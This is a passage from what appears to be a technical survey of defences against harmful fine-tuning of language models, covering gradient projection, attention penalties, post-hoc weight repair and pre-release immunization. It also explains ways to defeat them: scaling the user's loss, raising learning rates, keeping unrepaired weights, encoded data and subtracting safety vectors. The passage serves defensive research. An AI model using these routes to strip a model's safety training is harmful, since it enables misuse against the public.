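When a provider mixes in safety examples, each training step adds the gradient from the customer's data to the gradient from the safety data. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they oppose each other. It was 0.02 when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even −0.16 is close to a right angle, so the gradients conflict only slightly at any one step, but the conflict may accumulate over a run of a thousand steps.

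Their method, SafeGrad, checks for this conflict at every step. Write $u$ for the gradient of the user's loss and $s$ for the gradient of the safety loss. If $u \cdot s < 0$, SafeGrad removes the part of $u$ that points against $s$:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

The training step then uses $u' + \rho s$ as its gradient. This is gradient surgery, a technique borrowed from training on several tasks at once. SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's and the current model's answers to harmful prompts.

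SafeGrad's advantage over a distance penalty is that it can restrict a weight that affects safety without restricting one that doesn't. Suppose the user's data pulls both $w_1$ and $w_2$ toward 4, but only $w_1$ affects safety. A distance penalty with $\rho = 3$ holds both weights at 1. SafeGrad removes the pull on $w_1$, which ends near 0, and lets $w_2$ reach 4.

To a first approximation, the user's part of the step has no effect on the safety loss, because $u'$ is perpendicular to the gradient of that loss. This approximation is good only for small steps and only for the safety examples in the current batch. Yi and colleagues also trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the actual update is not exactly perpendicular to the gradient.

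SafeGrad's standard experiment trained a small adapter for Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of the sentiment task, 10 percent of them harmful, and gave SafeGrad 100 safety examples. The harmful score fell from 51.0 percent without a defense to 3.9 percent with SafeGrad, and accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.6 percent. With 25 percent harmful data, the harmful score was only 4.2 percent. This is far better than SafeInstr, but the projection may not explain all of the improvement. SafeGrad takes a batch of safety examples at every step and gives its loss full weight, while SafeInstr had one safety example for every ten of the user's. The choice of safety loss matters too. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 percent using the KL divergence and 31.5 percent using ordinary training on safe answers.

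SafeGrad did less well in *Surgery*'s tests. On Llama3-8B and the sentiment task, Yi and colleagues report an average harmful score of 2.9 percent over harmful shares from 5 to 25 percent, whereas *Surgery* reports 16.1 percent at a 10 percent share. *Surgery* trained all the weights instead of an adapter and used a different classifier. Its scores also start higher. On the math task, the undefended model scored 15.1 percent after training on entirely harmless data. The gap is therefore not all due to harmful examples getting past SafeGrad, but a provider clearly could not count on 2.9 percent in its own setup.

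Nguyen and colleagues' Antibody changes how much each example contributes to the gradient. It has two stages. In a separate alignment stage, before any customer uploads data, the provider trains the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients at first. During the customer's run, Antibody then compares how likely the model finds the customer's answer $y_i$ with how likely it finds a generic refusal $y_r$:

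$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current model, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights $\sigma_i$ differ. Antibody multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. The experiments use $\tau = 1$, so an example with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. A safety-trained model should give harmful answers low scores because, on those prompts, it is more likely to refuse than to comply.

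On Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 examples from the math task and 20 percent harmful data, Antibody lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 1.2 percent and raised accuracy from 10.9 to 15.1. The first part of the alignment stage, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, lowered the harmful score to 13.0. Adding the weights lowered it to 4.4, and adding an alignment-stage term that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2. Much of the protection therefore comes from the alignment stage, before the user's training run.

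Antibody was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where the harmful score was 24.2 percent, compared with 39.5 without a defense and 11.4 with Lisa. These figures come from a single run of 100 epochs, but open-ended instructions are closer than sentiment labels to what many customers want. Antibody's weights are relative, like those in BDS, so a batch that is entirely harmful still influences training. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful shares up to 25 percent.

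*Surgery*, despite its name, does not project gradients. It adds a penalty based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens when it processes a given one. Attention runs through many parallel units called heads, and a head often gives a disproportionate share of its attention to one token, usually the first in the text. For each head $h$, *Surgery* measures how much attention this token receives on average when the text is a harmful question with a harmful answer, and subtracts the same quantity for a harmful question with a refusal. The difference is $d_h$, and training minimizes

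$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0, d_h)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads. The provider computes the penalty from its own harmful and safe examples, so it doesn't have to know which of the customer's examples are harmful. On Llama3-8B with the math task and 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score fell from 27.6 to 8.9 percent, and accuracy rose from 64.7 to 68.5.

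The penalty in *Surgery* may work, but the paper's explanation is less convincing than its result, because the evidence that heads with a positive $d_h$ cause harmful behavior is thin. For models trained with Lisa, the number of these heads rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to one half. *Surgery* also reports an experiment that switched heads off, but it contradicts itself about the outcome. It states in one sentence that switching off heads with a positive $d_h$ makes the model more harmful, while its argument depends on the opposite.

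### Customers who need a large change

A regularizer interferes little with an honest customer's training if the task needs only small changes or changes unrelated to safety. Most of the experiments use such tasks, like labeling sentiment, sorting news and solving school math problems, which don't require the model to answer anything it would normally refuse. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the gradients on harmless data, and raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4 to 3.4 and accuracy only from 93.9 to 92.8 percent.

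Even so, some methods can lower accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on entirely harmless math data, Lisa reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 12.2 to 10.0 percent. In *Surgery*'s tests on Llama3-8B, SafeGrad reduced accuracy from 67.2 to 62.5 percent, while Lisa raised it slightly.

The conflict is sharper when the customer legitimately wants the model to stop refusing something. A poison control center needs direct answers about lethal doses, and a security company needs a model that will analyze malicious code. If the safe model tends to refuse such requests, Antibody will give the customer's best examples low weights. SafeGrad will remove the part of the gradient that would train the model to answer, if the safety data contains similar requests with refusals. In the one-weight example, no value of $\rho$ can both keep the weight near 0 and let it reach the $w = 4$ that the task requires.

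A provider could relax the penalty or change the safety data for customers it trusts. It would then have to judge the customer and their purpose by some means other than the training run.

### Who writes the objective

All these methods assume that the provider writes the training objective and that the user can't remove the added term. Yi and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and *Surgery* all describe a service in which the user uploads data and the provider runs the training. The user can still influence the balance between the objective's terms through the data, as SafeInstr's results show.

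With configurable hosted access, the term stays in place, but the customer's settings may weaken it, most directly by reducing the penalty's weight. In the one-weight example, lowering $\rho$ from 3 to 0.1 moves the result from 1 to 3.64, which is almost as bad as deleting the penalty. Similarly, *Surgery* reports a harmful score of 8.9 percent with $\lambda = 300$ and 25.0 percent with $\lambda = 0.1$, close to the 27.6 percent of a model without the defense. A provider would presumably not let customers set a safety penalty's weight, but OpenAI does let them set beta, a similar weight, in preference training.

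The learning rate is a less obvious problem. In the one-weight example, it doesn't affect where training ends, provided the steps are small enough for training to settle. In large models, however, a higher rate can weaken the defense. When *Surgery* raised the learning rate tenfold, the harmful score with its defense rose from 8.9 to 23.3 percent. Accuracy on the math task also fell to 6.2 percent, so an attacker might end up with a compliant but fairly useless model. Antibody's harmful score also began to rise steeply at ten times its usual learning rate, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

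Antibody also depends on the training method, because it sets its weights by comparing a refusal with an answer that the customer supplied. In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies no answers. Nguyen and colleagues leave both reinforcement and preference training to future work, although OpenAI's service has offered both.

If users write their own training code, the provider can ensure that its regularization term is applied only by enforcing it on its own machines. Including the term in a software library's recommended loss function is not enough, because the user can replace that function. On a service like Tinker, where the user's computer calculates the loss and sends back derivatives, the provider would have to add the term's gradient on the server before updating the weights.

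Even then, the user might be able to overwhelm the provider's penalty. If the penalty stays at $\rho = 3$ in the one-weight example, multiplying the user's loss by 30 moves the result to $4 \cdot 30/(30+3) = 3.64$, the same as reducing $\rho$ to 0.1. The provider could prevent this by limiting the size of the user's gradient. It could also apply SafeGrad's projection on the server, which would remove the opposing part of the gradient however large the user made it. That might work better than a fixed penalty, but Yi and colleagues tested only ordinary training on example answers, not users who write a loss to defeat the projection. If the service lets customers export the weights, they can continue training elsewhere without the provider's term.

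## Realignment after training

Aggressive training settings can weaken a regularizer. Post-hoc realignment instead changes the model's weights after fine-tuning to restore its refusals before the customer can use it. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, providers rarely consider repeating the original safety training because the safety dataset is usually too large to train on again for every job, and the extra training may undo some of what the customer wanted.

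The repairs that take less compute use the provider's access to both the safe weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. Subtracting $\theta_0$ from $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ gives the update, which contains every change fine-tuning made to the model, and the hard part is separating the harmful changes from the useful ones.

### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treat the update as a shift $\delta_{\text{task}}$ that the customer wants plus a step backward along a direction $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ that makes the model safer. Their method, RESTA, adds some of that direction back:

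$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If the provider picks $\gamma = \lambda$, only the wanted shift remains, but the provider doesn't know $\lambda$. For example, if a model with two weights has a safety vector of (6, 0) and an update of (−3, 4), adding half the safety vector to the update gives (0, 4), which repairs the damage completely. If the update were (−5, 4), adding half the safety vector would give (−2, 4), and some of the damage would remain.

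To obtain the safety vector, the provider deliberately makes a copy of its model unsafe by fine-tuning it on harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracts the copy's weights from $\theta_0$. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 questions. They could instead have subtracted the base model, which precedes chat and safety training, but that difference would also contain whatever made the model helpful. The provider can reuse one vector for many customers, though adapters and full fine-tuning need separate ones. It also has to guard the vector, because an attacker could subtract it from a safe model to make that model unsafe.

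Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets and asked it 550 harmful questions. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2 percent of them. After training with adapters, the average rose to 33.6 percent, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2 percent. With full fine-tuning, RESTA lowered the average from 22.2 to 4.7 percent. The 100 questions used to create the safety vector came from this same test set, which inflates the result, but RESTA also lowered the adapter models' rate of unsafe answers on a separate set of questions, from 18.2 to 5.9 percent.

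In most cases, RESTA only slightly reduced performance on the customer's task. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 percent of their value with adapters and 0.5 percent with full fine-tuning. The loss was larger in programming, where training an adapter had raised the score from 11.6 to 15.9 and RESTA lowered it to 14.6, erasing more than a quarter of the gain.

### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the very difference that Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid. For each layer, they subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones and use the result to build a projection:

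$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The method replaces a layer's update $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold $\tau$. A low similarity means that much of the update lies outside the subspace that $V$ spans, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that this part causes the damage. The provider needs no data or further training, only the two sets of weights, which developers of open models often publish.

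Suppose the subspace is the direction (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4). The projection keeps the first component and deletes the second, leaving (3, 0). The cosine between the old and new updates is $9/(5 \cdot 3) = 0.6$, so Safe LoRA makes this change if $\tau$ is 0.7 but leaves the layer alone if $\tau$ is 0.35. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) notes that a projection gives the closest approximation within the subspace. Here (3, 0) is the nearest point on the line to (3, 4) in weights, but it may not be the nearest in behavior. If the model learned the customer's task in the second weight, with a task loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2-4)^2$, the deletion raises the loss from 0 back to 8, its value before training. The formula makes the same deletion when the second weight carried the harm, in which case it is the right repair.

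The formula also ignores sign. It changes an update of (−3, 4) to (−3, 0), which keeps the full step against the safety direction and removes everything else. In RESTA's account, that step is the damage. The two methods are therefore based on conflicting assumptions about where the harm is in the weights, and if RESTA's assumption is right, an exact projection should fail.

Safe LoRA may work in practice partly because Hsu and colleagues used a faster substitute for the exact projection $\hat{C}$ in their main results. If $V$ is a square matrix of full rank, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The substitute, $C = VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$, also rescales the part of the update it keeps. In the example, if $V$ is the column (0.1, 0), the update (3, 4) becomes (0.3, 0), which is almost no update.

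In one experiment, Safe LoRA seems to have produced nearly the same model the provider could have had by discarding the adapter. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the score from 1.058 to 4.66, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.055. The score for general ability returned to 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original model.

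The more informative test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarizing dialogues, because here the defense could also remove a useful skill. Safe LoRA cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognizable refusal from 45.5 to 8.8 percent. The summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, well above the original model's 34. Safe LoRA projected seven of the adapter's layers, about 11 percent, and projecting more made the summaries worse.

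How much task performance a customer loses to a repair should depend on how much safety and ordinary ability share directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured this overlap as typically below 0.1 when safety training used an adapter, but generally above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. This suggests that repairs derived from fully trained chat models should reduce task performance more. But RESTA reduced task performance less with full fine-tuning, so the overlap explains at most part of the loss.

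### Setting weights to zero

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete weights from the finished model. They run a set $D$ of harmful questions and answers through it and score each weight by its size and the strength of the signals that reach it:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\|X_j\|_2, \qquad \tilde{w} = (1-m)\odot w$$

Here $X_j$ is the input to weight $j$. The mask $m$ is 1 for the share $\alpha$ of weights with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the top-scoring weights become zero. The provider must hold the fine-tuned weights and some harmful examples; the experiments used 2,000. The repair took about 2.4 minutes, after a 47-minute fine-tuning run.

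When 20 percent of the sentiment task's training data was harmful, Antidote lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 79.4 to 64.6 percent and reduced accuracy by about two points. The model was hardly repaired, since it still gave harmful answers to almost two thirds of the test prompts. Raising $\alpha$, the share of weights deleted, from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered the harmful score to 57.0 but also reduced accuracy to 80.1. On the math task, accuracy fell from 21.9 to 16.1 even though Antidote deleted a smaller share of the weights. Antidote also made results slightly worse for honest customers. After training on entirely harmless sentiment data, the harmful score was 52.3 without Antidote and 52.9 with it, while accuracy fell from 95.9 to 93.6.

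Huang and colleagues attribute Antidote's effect to removing "harmful parameters", but their control experiment gives this little support. When they scored the weights using harmless data, the average harmful score was 68.5, compared with 67.4 using harmful data. Most of the effect seems to come from deleting influential weights of any kind.

### A learned correction

Adding random noise to a fine-tuned model also lowers its harmful score, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, discovered, but enough noise to help much also ruins the customer's task. Panacea looks for a better-aimed change. Let $g$ be the loss on the customer's data and $h$ the loss on a set of harmful examples that the provider holds. The method searches for weights $w$ and a correction $\varepsilon$ of limited size that solve

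$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)\big) - g(w), \qquad \varepsilon_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w_t)}{\|\nabla h(w_t)\|}$$

The provider chooses $\lambda$ here. The correction points in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, which makes harmful answers less likely. At each step, the provider computes the correction $\varepsilon_t$ from the current weights, then adjusts the weights to fit the customer's data and to make the correction more effective. After the last step, it adds the latest correction to the weights and serves the result.

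Panacea is only partly a repair after training, because the provider must also run the training itself and compute three gradients per step instead of the usual one. But the correction accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harmful score. On the math task with 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score was 45.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.3 after Panacea's training without the correction, and 20.1 with it. Accuracy with the correction was 16.7 percent, compared with 16.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. On harmless data, accuracy fell from 16.4 to 15.0. Increasing $\lambda$ tenfold reduced the harmful score to 5.3 but roughly halved accuracy.

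Wang and colleagues also compared three of the repairs on models that their developers had already safety-trained, using the math task:

| Method | Harmful score, Llama2-7B-Chat | Harmful score, Gemma2-9B-It | Harmful score, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.2 | 54.4 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 54.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 54.8 |
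| Antidote | 37.3 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 30.5 | 52.2 |
| Panacea | 35.7 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 54.5 |

This later comparison is not independent, since Wang and colleagues developed Panacea and one of them led the work on Antidote. Safe LoRA, which had restored Llama-2-7B-Chat almost perfectly in its own paper, had no effect here, good or bad. This would happen if the threshold selected very few layers or if the projection was close to the identity. *SafeMERGE* (2025), by another group, re-ran Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models and tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0, so a provider that adopts a published value could easily get a repair that does nothing.

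### Not knowing what caused the damage

This family is attractive mainly because the provider doesn't need to know which examples or settings broke the model. Huang and colleagues call Antidote "agnostic to the training details", and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that Antidote stays stable while other defenses degrade.

There is fairly good evidence that Antidote is less sensitive to training settings than Lisa, a defense that acts during training. Huang and colleagues trained on the math task with 20 percent harmful data. When they raised the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the harmful score with Lisa rose from 55.0 to 77.3 percent, close to the 79.8 of an undefended model, while the score with Antidote rose from 61.8 to 68.8. Going from 5 to 40 epochs raised Lisa's score from 54.8 to 75.0, while Antidote's fell slightly, from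 66.8 to 63.6. However, all four Antidote scores are above 60 percent, a level no provider would accept.

The claim that these defenses work regardless of the fine-tuning data is less well supported. In *Antidote*, the harmful score stayed between 61.2 and 64.6 as the harmful share of the data rose from 5 to 50 percent. But the undefended model already scored 76.7 at 5 percent, so the attack had little room to get worse. Wang and colleagues tested a weaker attack, with fewer examples and a lower learning rate. As the harmful share rose from 5 to 20 percent, the harmful score rose from 14.0 to 35.3 with Antidote and from 9.9 to 34.8 with Panacea.

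The repairs also have settings, and the right values depend on the damage. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer after purely harmful training, about 11 percent of the layers for Llama-2 on the summary task, and about 35 percent for Llama-3. To find the right values, a provider would have to test each repaired model for both safety and task performance, and it may have no good test of the customer's task. RESTA does better on this point. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same vector and $\gamma = 0.5$ for all five datasets, and every model improved, though unsafe answers still ranged from 6 to 21 percent with adapters.

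All four papers damaged their models by supervised training on example answers. They did not test whether the repairs work equally well after reinforcement learning or after training with a user-written loss.

### Harm that ordinary test questions miss

A repair built from plain harmful questions can leave harmful behavior that those questions don't bring out. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the RESTA experiments used only harmless training data, and those for Safe LoRA and Antidote used harmless or openly harmful data. None of the three evaluations covered harmful data written in a code. A model trained on such data may refuse a plain question but answer the encoded version. Hidden triggers pose the same problem. In either case, a provider that checks its repair with plain questions would see a low harmful score whether or not the repair had worked.

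Antidote and Panacea seem particularly exposed because they choose which weights to change by running the provider's harmful examples through the model. Wang and colleagues tested attack data from a different source than the provider's, but it was still in plain text. Panacea lowered the harmful score from 74.6 to 11.7 percent when 5 percent of the data was harmful, but only from 84.8 to 41.7 percent when 10 percent was.

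RESTA's repair also left models less safe in Chinese than in English. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the safety vector from English questions. For the adapters trained on Chinese and English instructions, the repaired models gave unsafe answers to about 14 percent of the English test questions but 38 percent of the same questions in Chinese. Part of this gap existed before fine-tuning, since the original model gave unsafe answers to 15 percent of the Chinese questions. Still, a provider that tested only in English would have greatly overestimated its repair.

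Safe LoRA uses no harmful examples, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of harmful questions. It might remove encoded harm along with the rest of an update, but it could equally leave that harm in place if it lies within the subspace the method projects onto. Hsu and colleagues concede that attackers who know the method might adapt to it.

### Keeping the unrepaired copy from the user

These defenses assume that the provider holds the finished model and that users reach only the repaired version. *Antidote* states this assumption explicitly. The key requirement is that users can't access the weights between training and repair.

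These defenses do not cover a user who keeps the unrepaired weights. They also do not cover one who keeps only the adapter if the original model is public, because the user can merge the two to rebuild the damaged model. A service that exports trained weights could repair them first and withhold every earlier checkpoint, but the user could then fine-tune the repaired model again, and none of these four methods is designed to withstand that.

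By contrast, a cooperative user who fine-tunes an open model on their own hardware and worries that it may no longer refuse harmful requests can run Safe LoRA with the two published versions of the model. They don't need to collect any harmful data, but they would have to choose the threshold and check the result themselves.

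## Immunization before release

Realignment works only on a model the provider still holds. In immunization, the developer prepares the model once, before any user fine-tunes it, and does nothing during or after fine-tuning. The preparation is the same whether the developer then sells access through a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights.

In most immunization methods, the developer simulates an attack while training the model to refuse, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves little. The methods differ mainly in what they simulate, and a real attack may be quite different from the simulated one.

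### Four conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out what an immunized model must do. $M_t$ is the ordinary safety-trained model after $t$ steps of further training, and $M^*_t$ is the immunized model after the same number of steps. The function $f$ measures harmfulness, $g$ measures performance on harmless tasks, and $\phi$ is the most harm the defender will accept.

The first condition is resistance, which comes in two strengths:

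$$\text{strong: } f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{weak: } f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Resistance is strong if it holds however long the attacker trains, and weak if it holds only up to $T$ training steps. With weak resistance, the defender tries to make $T$ larger than the number of steps the attacker can run.

The second condition, stability, requires the immunized model to be about as useful as the original before anyone trains it further:

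$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

Generalization is the third. The defender won't have the attacker's data, so a model immunized with one harmful dataset must resist training on another that shares no examples with it:

$$D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \emptyset, \qquad f(M^*_t, D'_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi$$

The defender's and attacker's datasets can come from the same domain, such as two sets of toxic comments. In the harder, cross-domain case, the defender might immunize the model with toxic comments while the attacker trains it on answers to harmful questions.

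The last condition, trainability, requires harmless fine-tuning to work about as well as before, in about as many steps:

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can train is also safe from harmful training. But *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* argues that people who want to train such a model for legitimate uses would have a strong motive to undo the defense.

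The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, but the attacker its conditions are meant for has full weight access and may also change the loss function and the architecture. A model could therefore meet all four conditions and still be vulnerable to that attacker.

The formulas also leave out the learning rate. The paper partly makes up for this by advising testers to try learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it, as well as attacks designed with the defense in mind. For example, it suggests testing defenses that assume ordinary gradient descent with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

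### Vaccine: preparing for a shift in representations

Vaccine is one of the earliest defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, set out to make the model's safe answers survive the drift in internal representations that accompanies harmful fine-tuning. During safety training, Vaccine adds a disturbance $\epsilon_l$ to the output $e_l$ of each layer and solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; w, \epsilon), \qquad e_l = f_{w_l}(e_{l-1}) + \epsilon_l$$

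where $x_i$ is a harmful question, $y_i$ a safe answer and $f_{w_l}$ the computation in layer $l$. The inner problem is to find the disturbance of total size $\rho$ that does the most damage to the safe answers. To a first approximation the solution is

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L}, \dots, \nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L})\|}$$

so the layers where a shift hurts most receive the largest one. With two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, and $\rho = 10$, the shifts have lengths 6 and 8. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes the disturbance, and the second updates the weights to reduce the loss with the disturbance in place. This roughly doubles the training time. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a follow-up, asks whether every layer really needs a disturbance, because storing one for each layer takes a lot of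 memory.

Vaccine simulates the attack as a single worst-case shift computed only from safe answers, with no harmful training. Choosing the shift's direction seems to matter, since random noise gave a worse trade-off. One level of noise left a harmful score of 56.0 percent and 73.8 percent accuracy on the sentiment task, while a computed shift gave 49.0 and 93.6 percent.

The original 2024 results were modest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples of the sentiment task. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 percent when 5 percent of the data was harmful, but only from 60.0 to 56.6 percent when 20 percent was. The models were also far from safe before fine-tuning on customer data. The Vaccine model already had a harmful score of 43.8 percent, so the experiment mostly tested whether a poorly aligned model would get worse.

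### Booster: preparing for one harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulated the attack itself, or at least its first step. Let $f$ now stand for the loss on safe answers and $h$ for the loss on harmful ones. Booster minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\left( h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The large bracket is how much the harmful loss falls after one training step of length $\alpha$ on harmful data. For a small step, this is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so Booster in effect favors weights where the model gives safe answers and the harmful loss has little slope. For example, if a model has a single weight that starts at $w = 0$ and its harmful loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss from 8 to 7.605. Booster's extra term penalizes this drop of 0.395.

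Booster's penalty term applies only to the fall in the harmful loss, not to its level. In the experiments, the Booster model's harmful loss started lower than an ordinary safety-trained model's but fell much more slowly.

Booster's 2024 results were considerably better than Vaccine's. On the sentiment task, with Llama2-7B and 1,000 examples, Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 percent when a tenth of the data was harmful, while Vaccine lowered it to 28.3 percent. When a fifth of the data was harmful, Booster lowered the score from 61.7 to 25.5 percent. Accuracy did not fall. On open-ended instructions, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7 to 36.7 percent.

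More training also weakened the protection. Huang and colleagues kept a tenth of the examples harmful and raised the total from 500 to 2,500. With 20 epochs and batches of ten, this increased the number of training steps from 1,000 to 5,000. Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 to 50.9 percent, while the undefended model's rose from 13.6 to 75.3 percent. Booster therefore provides weak resistance, in the terms of the four conditions.

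Booster is also sensitive to its own settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 gave a harmful score of 72.4 percent, more than twice that of a model without the defense. Fifty harmful examples were enough to immunize the model, giving a score of 5.1 percent, but twenty gave 54.0 percent. A developer can't adjust these settings after release, so it would have to test the immunized model carefully first.

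Neither set of experiments gives strong evidence of generalization. Booster's experiments took the data for preparation and attack from the same collection of harmful questions and answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work, including Booster's, used overlapping subsets of that collection for preparation, attack and evaluation. Both papers also assumed data-only access.

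### Making the harmful loss badly shaped

Vaccine and Booster came with no theory of how long their protection should last. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, looked for one in the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains the curvature in every direction. Its condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. For a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at $w^*$, a standard result for gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate is

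$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

If $\kappa$ is close to 1, training gets near the minimum within a few steps. If $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. Zheng and colleagues therefore try to give the harmful task a large condition number while keeping the condition number of the developer's own task small.

Their analysis covers a very simple attacker. The model is a feature extractor followed by a classifier, and the attacker does linear probing, which means training a new linear classifier on top while leaving the extractor frozen. The extractor is linear too and just multiplies the input by a matrix $\theta$. With a squared-error loss and data $X$, the Hessian for the attacker's classifier is, up to a constant,

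$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

so the developer can change the attacker's curvature through $\theta$. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if $\theta$ makes the condition number much larger for the harmful data than it would be with the raw inputs, makes it no larger for the original task, and preserves performance on the original task.

For example, suppose a model has two features. The harmful data varies equally along both, so $K$ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, while the ordinary data varies ten times as much along the second, giving 1 and 100. If the extractor shrinks the second feature to a tenth, the harmful task's curvatures become 1 and 0.01, and its condition number rises from 1 to 100. The ordinary task's curvatures become 1 and 1, and its condition number falls from 100 to 1. This depends on the two datasets varying differently. If they had the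 same $K$, any change to the extractor that slowed one task would slow the other equally.

Zheng and colleagues also report success on nonlinear image classifiers, where their theory no longer strictly applies. Language models are even further from the setting the theory covers, and an attacker with full weight access has no reason to leave most of the model frozen. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-2-7B, its harmful score on the sentiment task was 38.6 percent, slightly worse than the 36.3 percent with ordinary safety training.

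### Steps at what learning rate?

The harmful task in the two-feature example has the same curvatures as this loss:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01)\,w_2^2$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - \eta$ and $w_2$ by $1 - 0.01\eta$. The steep direction limits the learning rate, because for any $\eta$ above 2 the weight $w_1$ grows in magnitude at every step. In the flat direction, the loss is multiplied by $(1 - 0.01\eta)^2$ per step.

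The condition number is 100 at both learning rates, but the loss in the flat direction takes 347 steps to halve at a rate of 0.1 and 19 steps at 1.9. The higher rate makes $w_1$ jump from one side of the minimum to the other, but each jump is smaller than the last, and after 19 steps less than 2 percent of the loss in the steep direction remains.

A claim that a safeguard lasts for some number of steps is therefore incomplete without the learning rate. A developer who tested this loss only at a learning rate of 0.1 could truthfully report that 300 steps were not enough to halve it, but an attacker who chose 1.9 would halve it in 19. The useful figure is the smallest number of steps the attacker would need at any learning rate they could use.

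Changing the curvatures shows which kinds of immunization would raise that figure:

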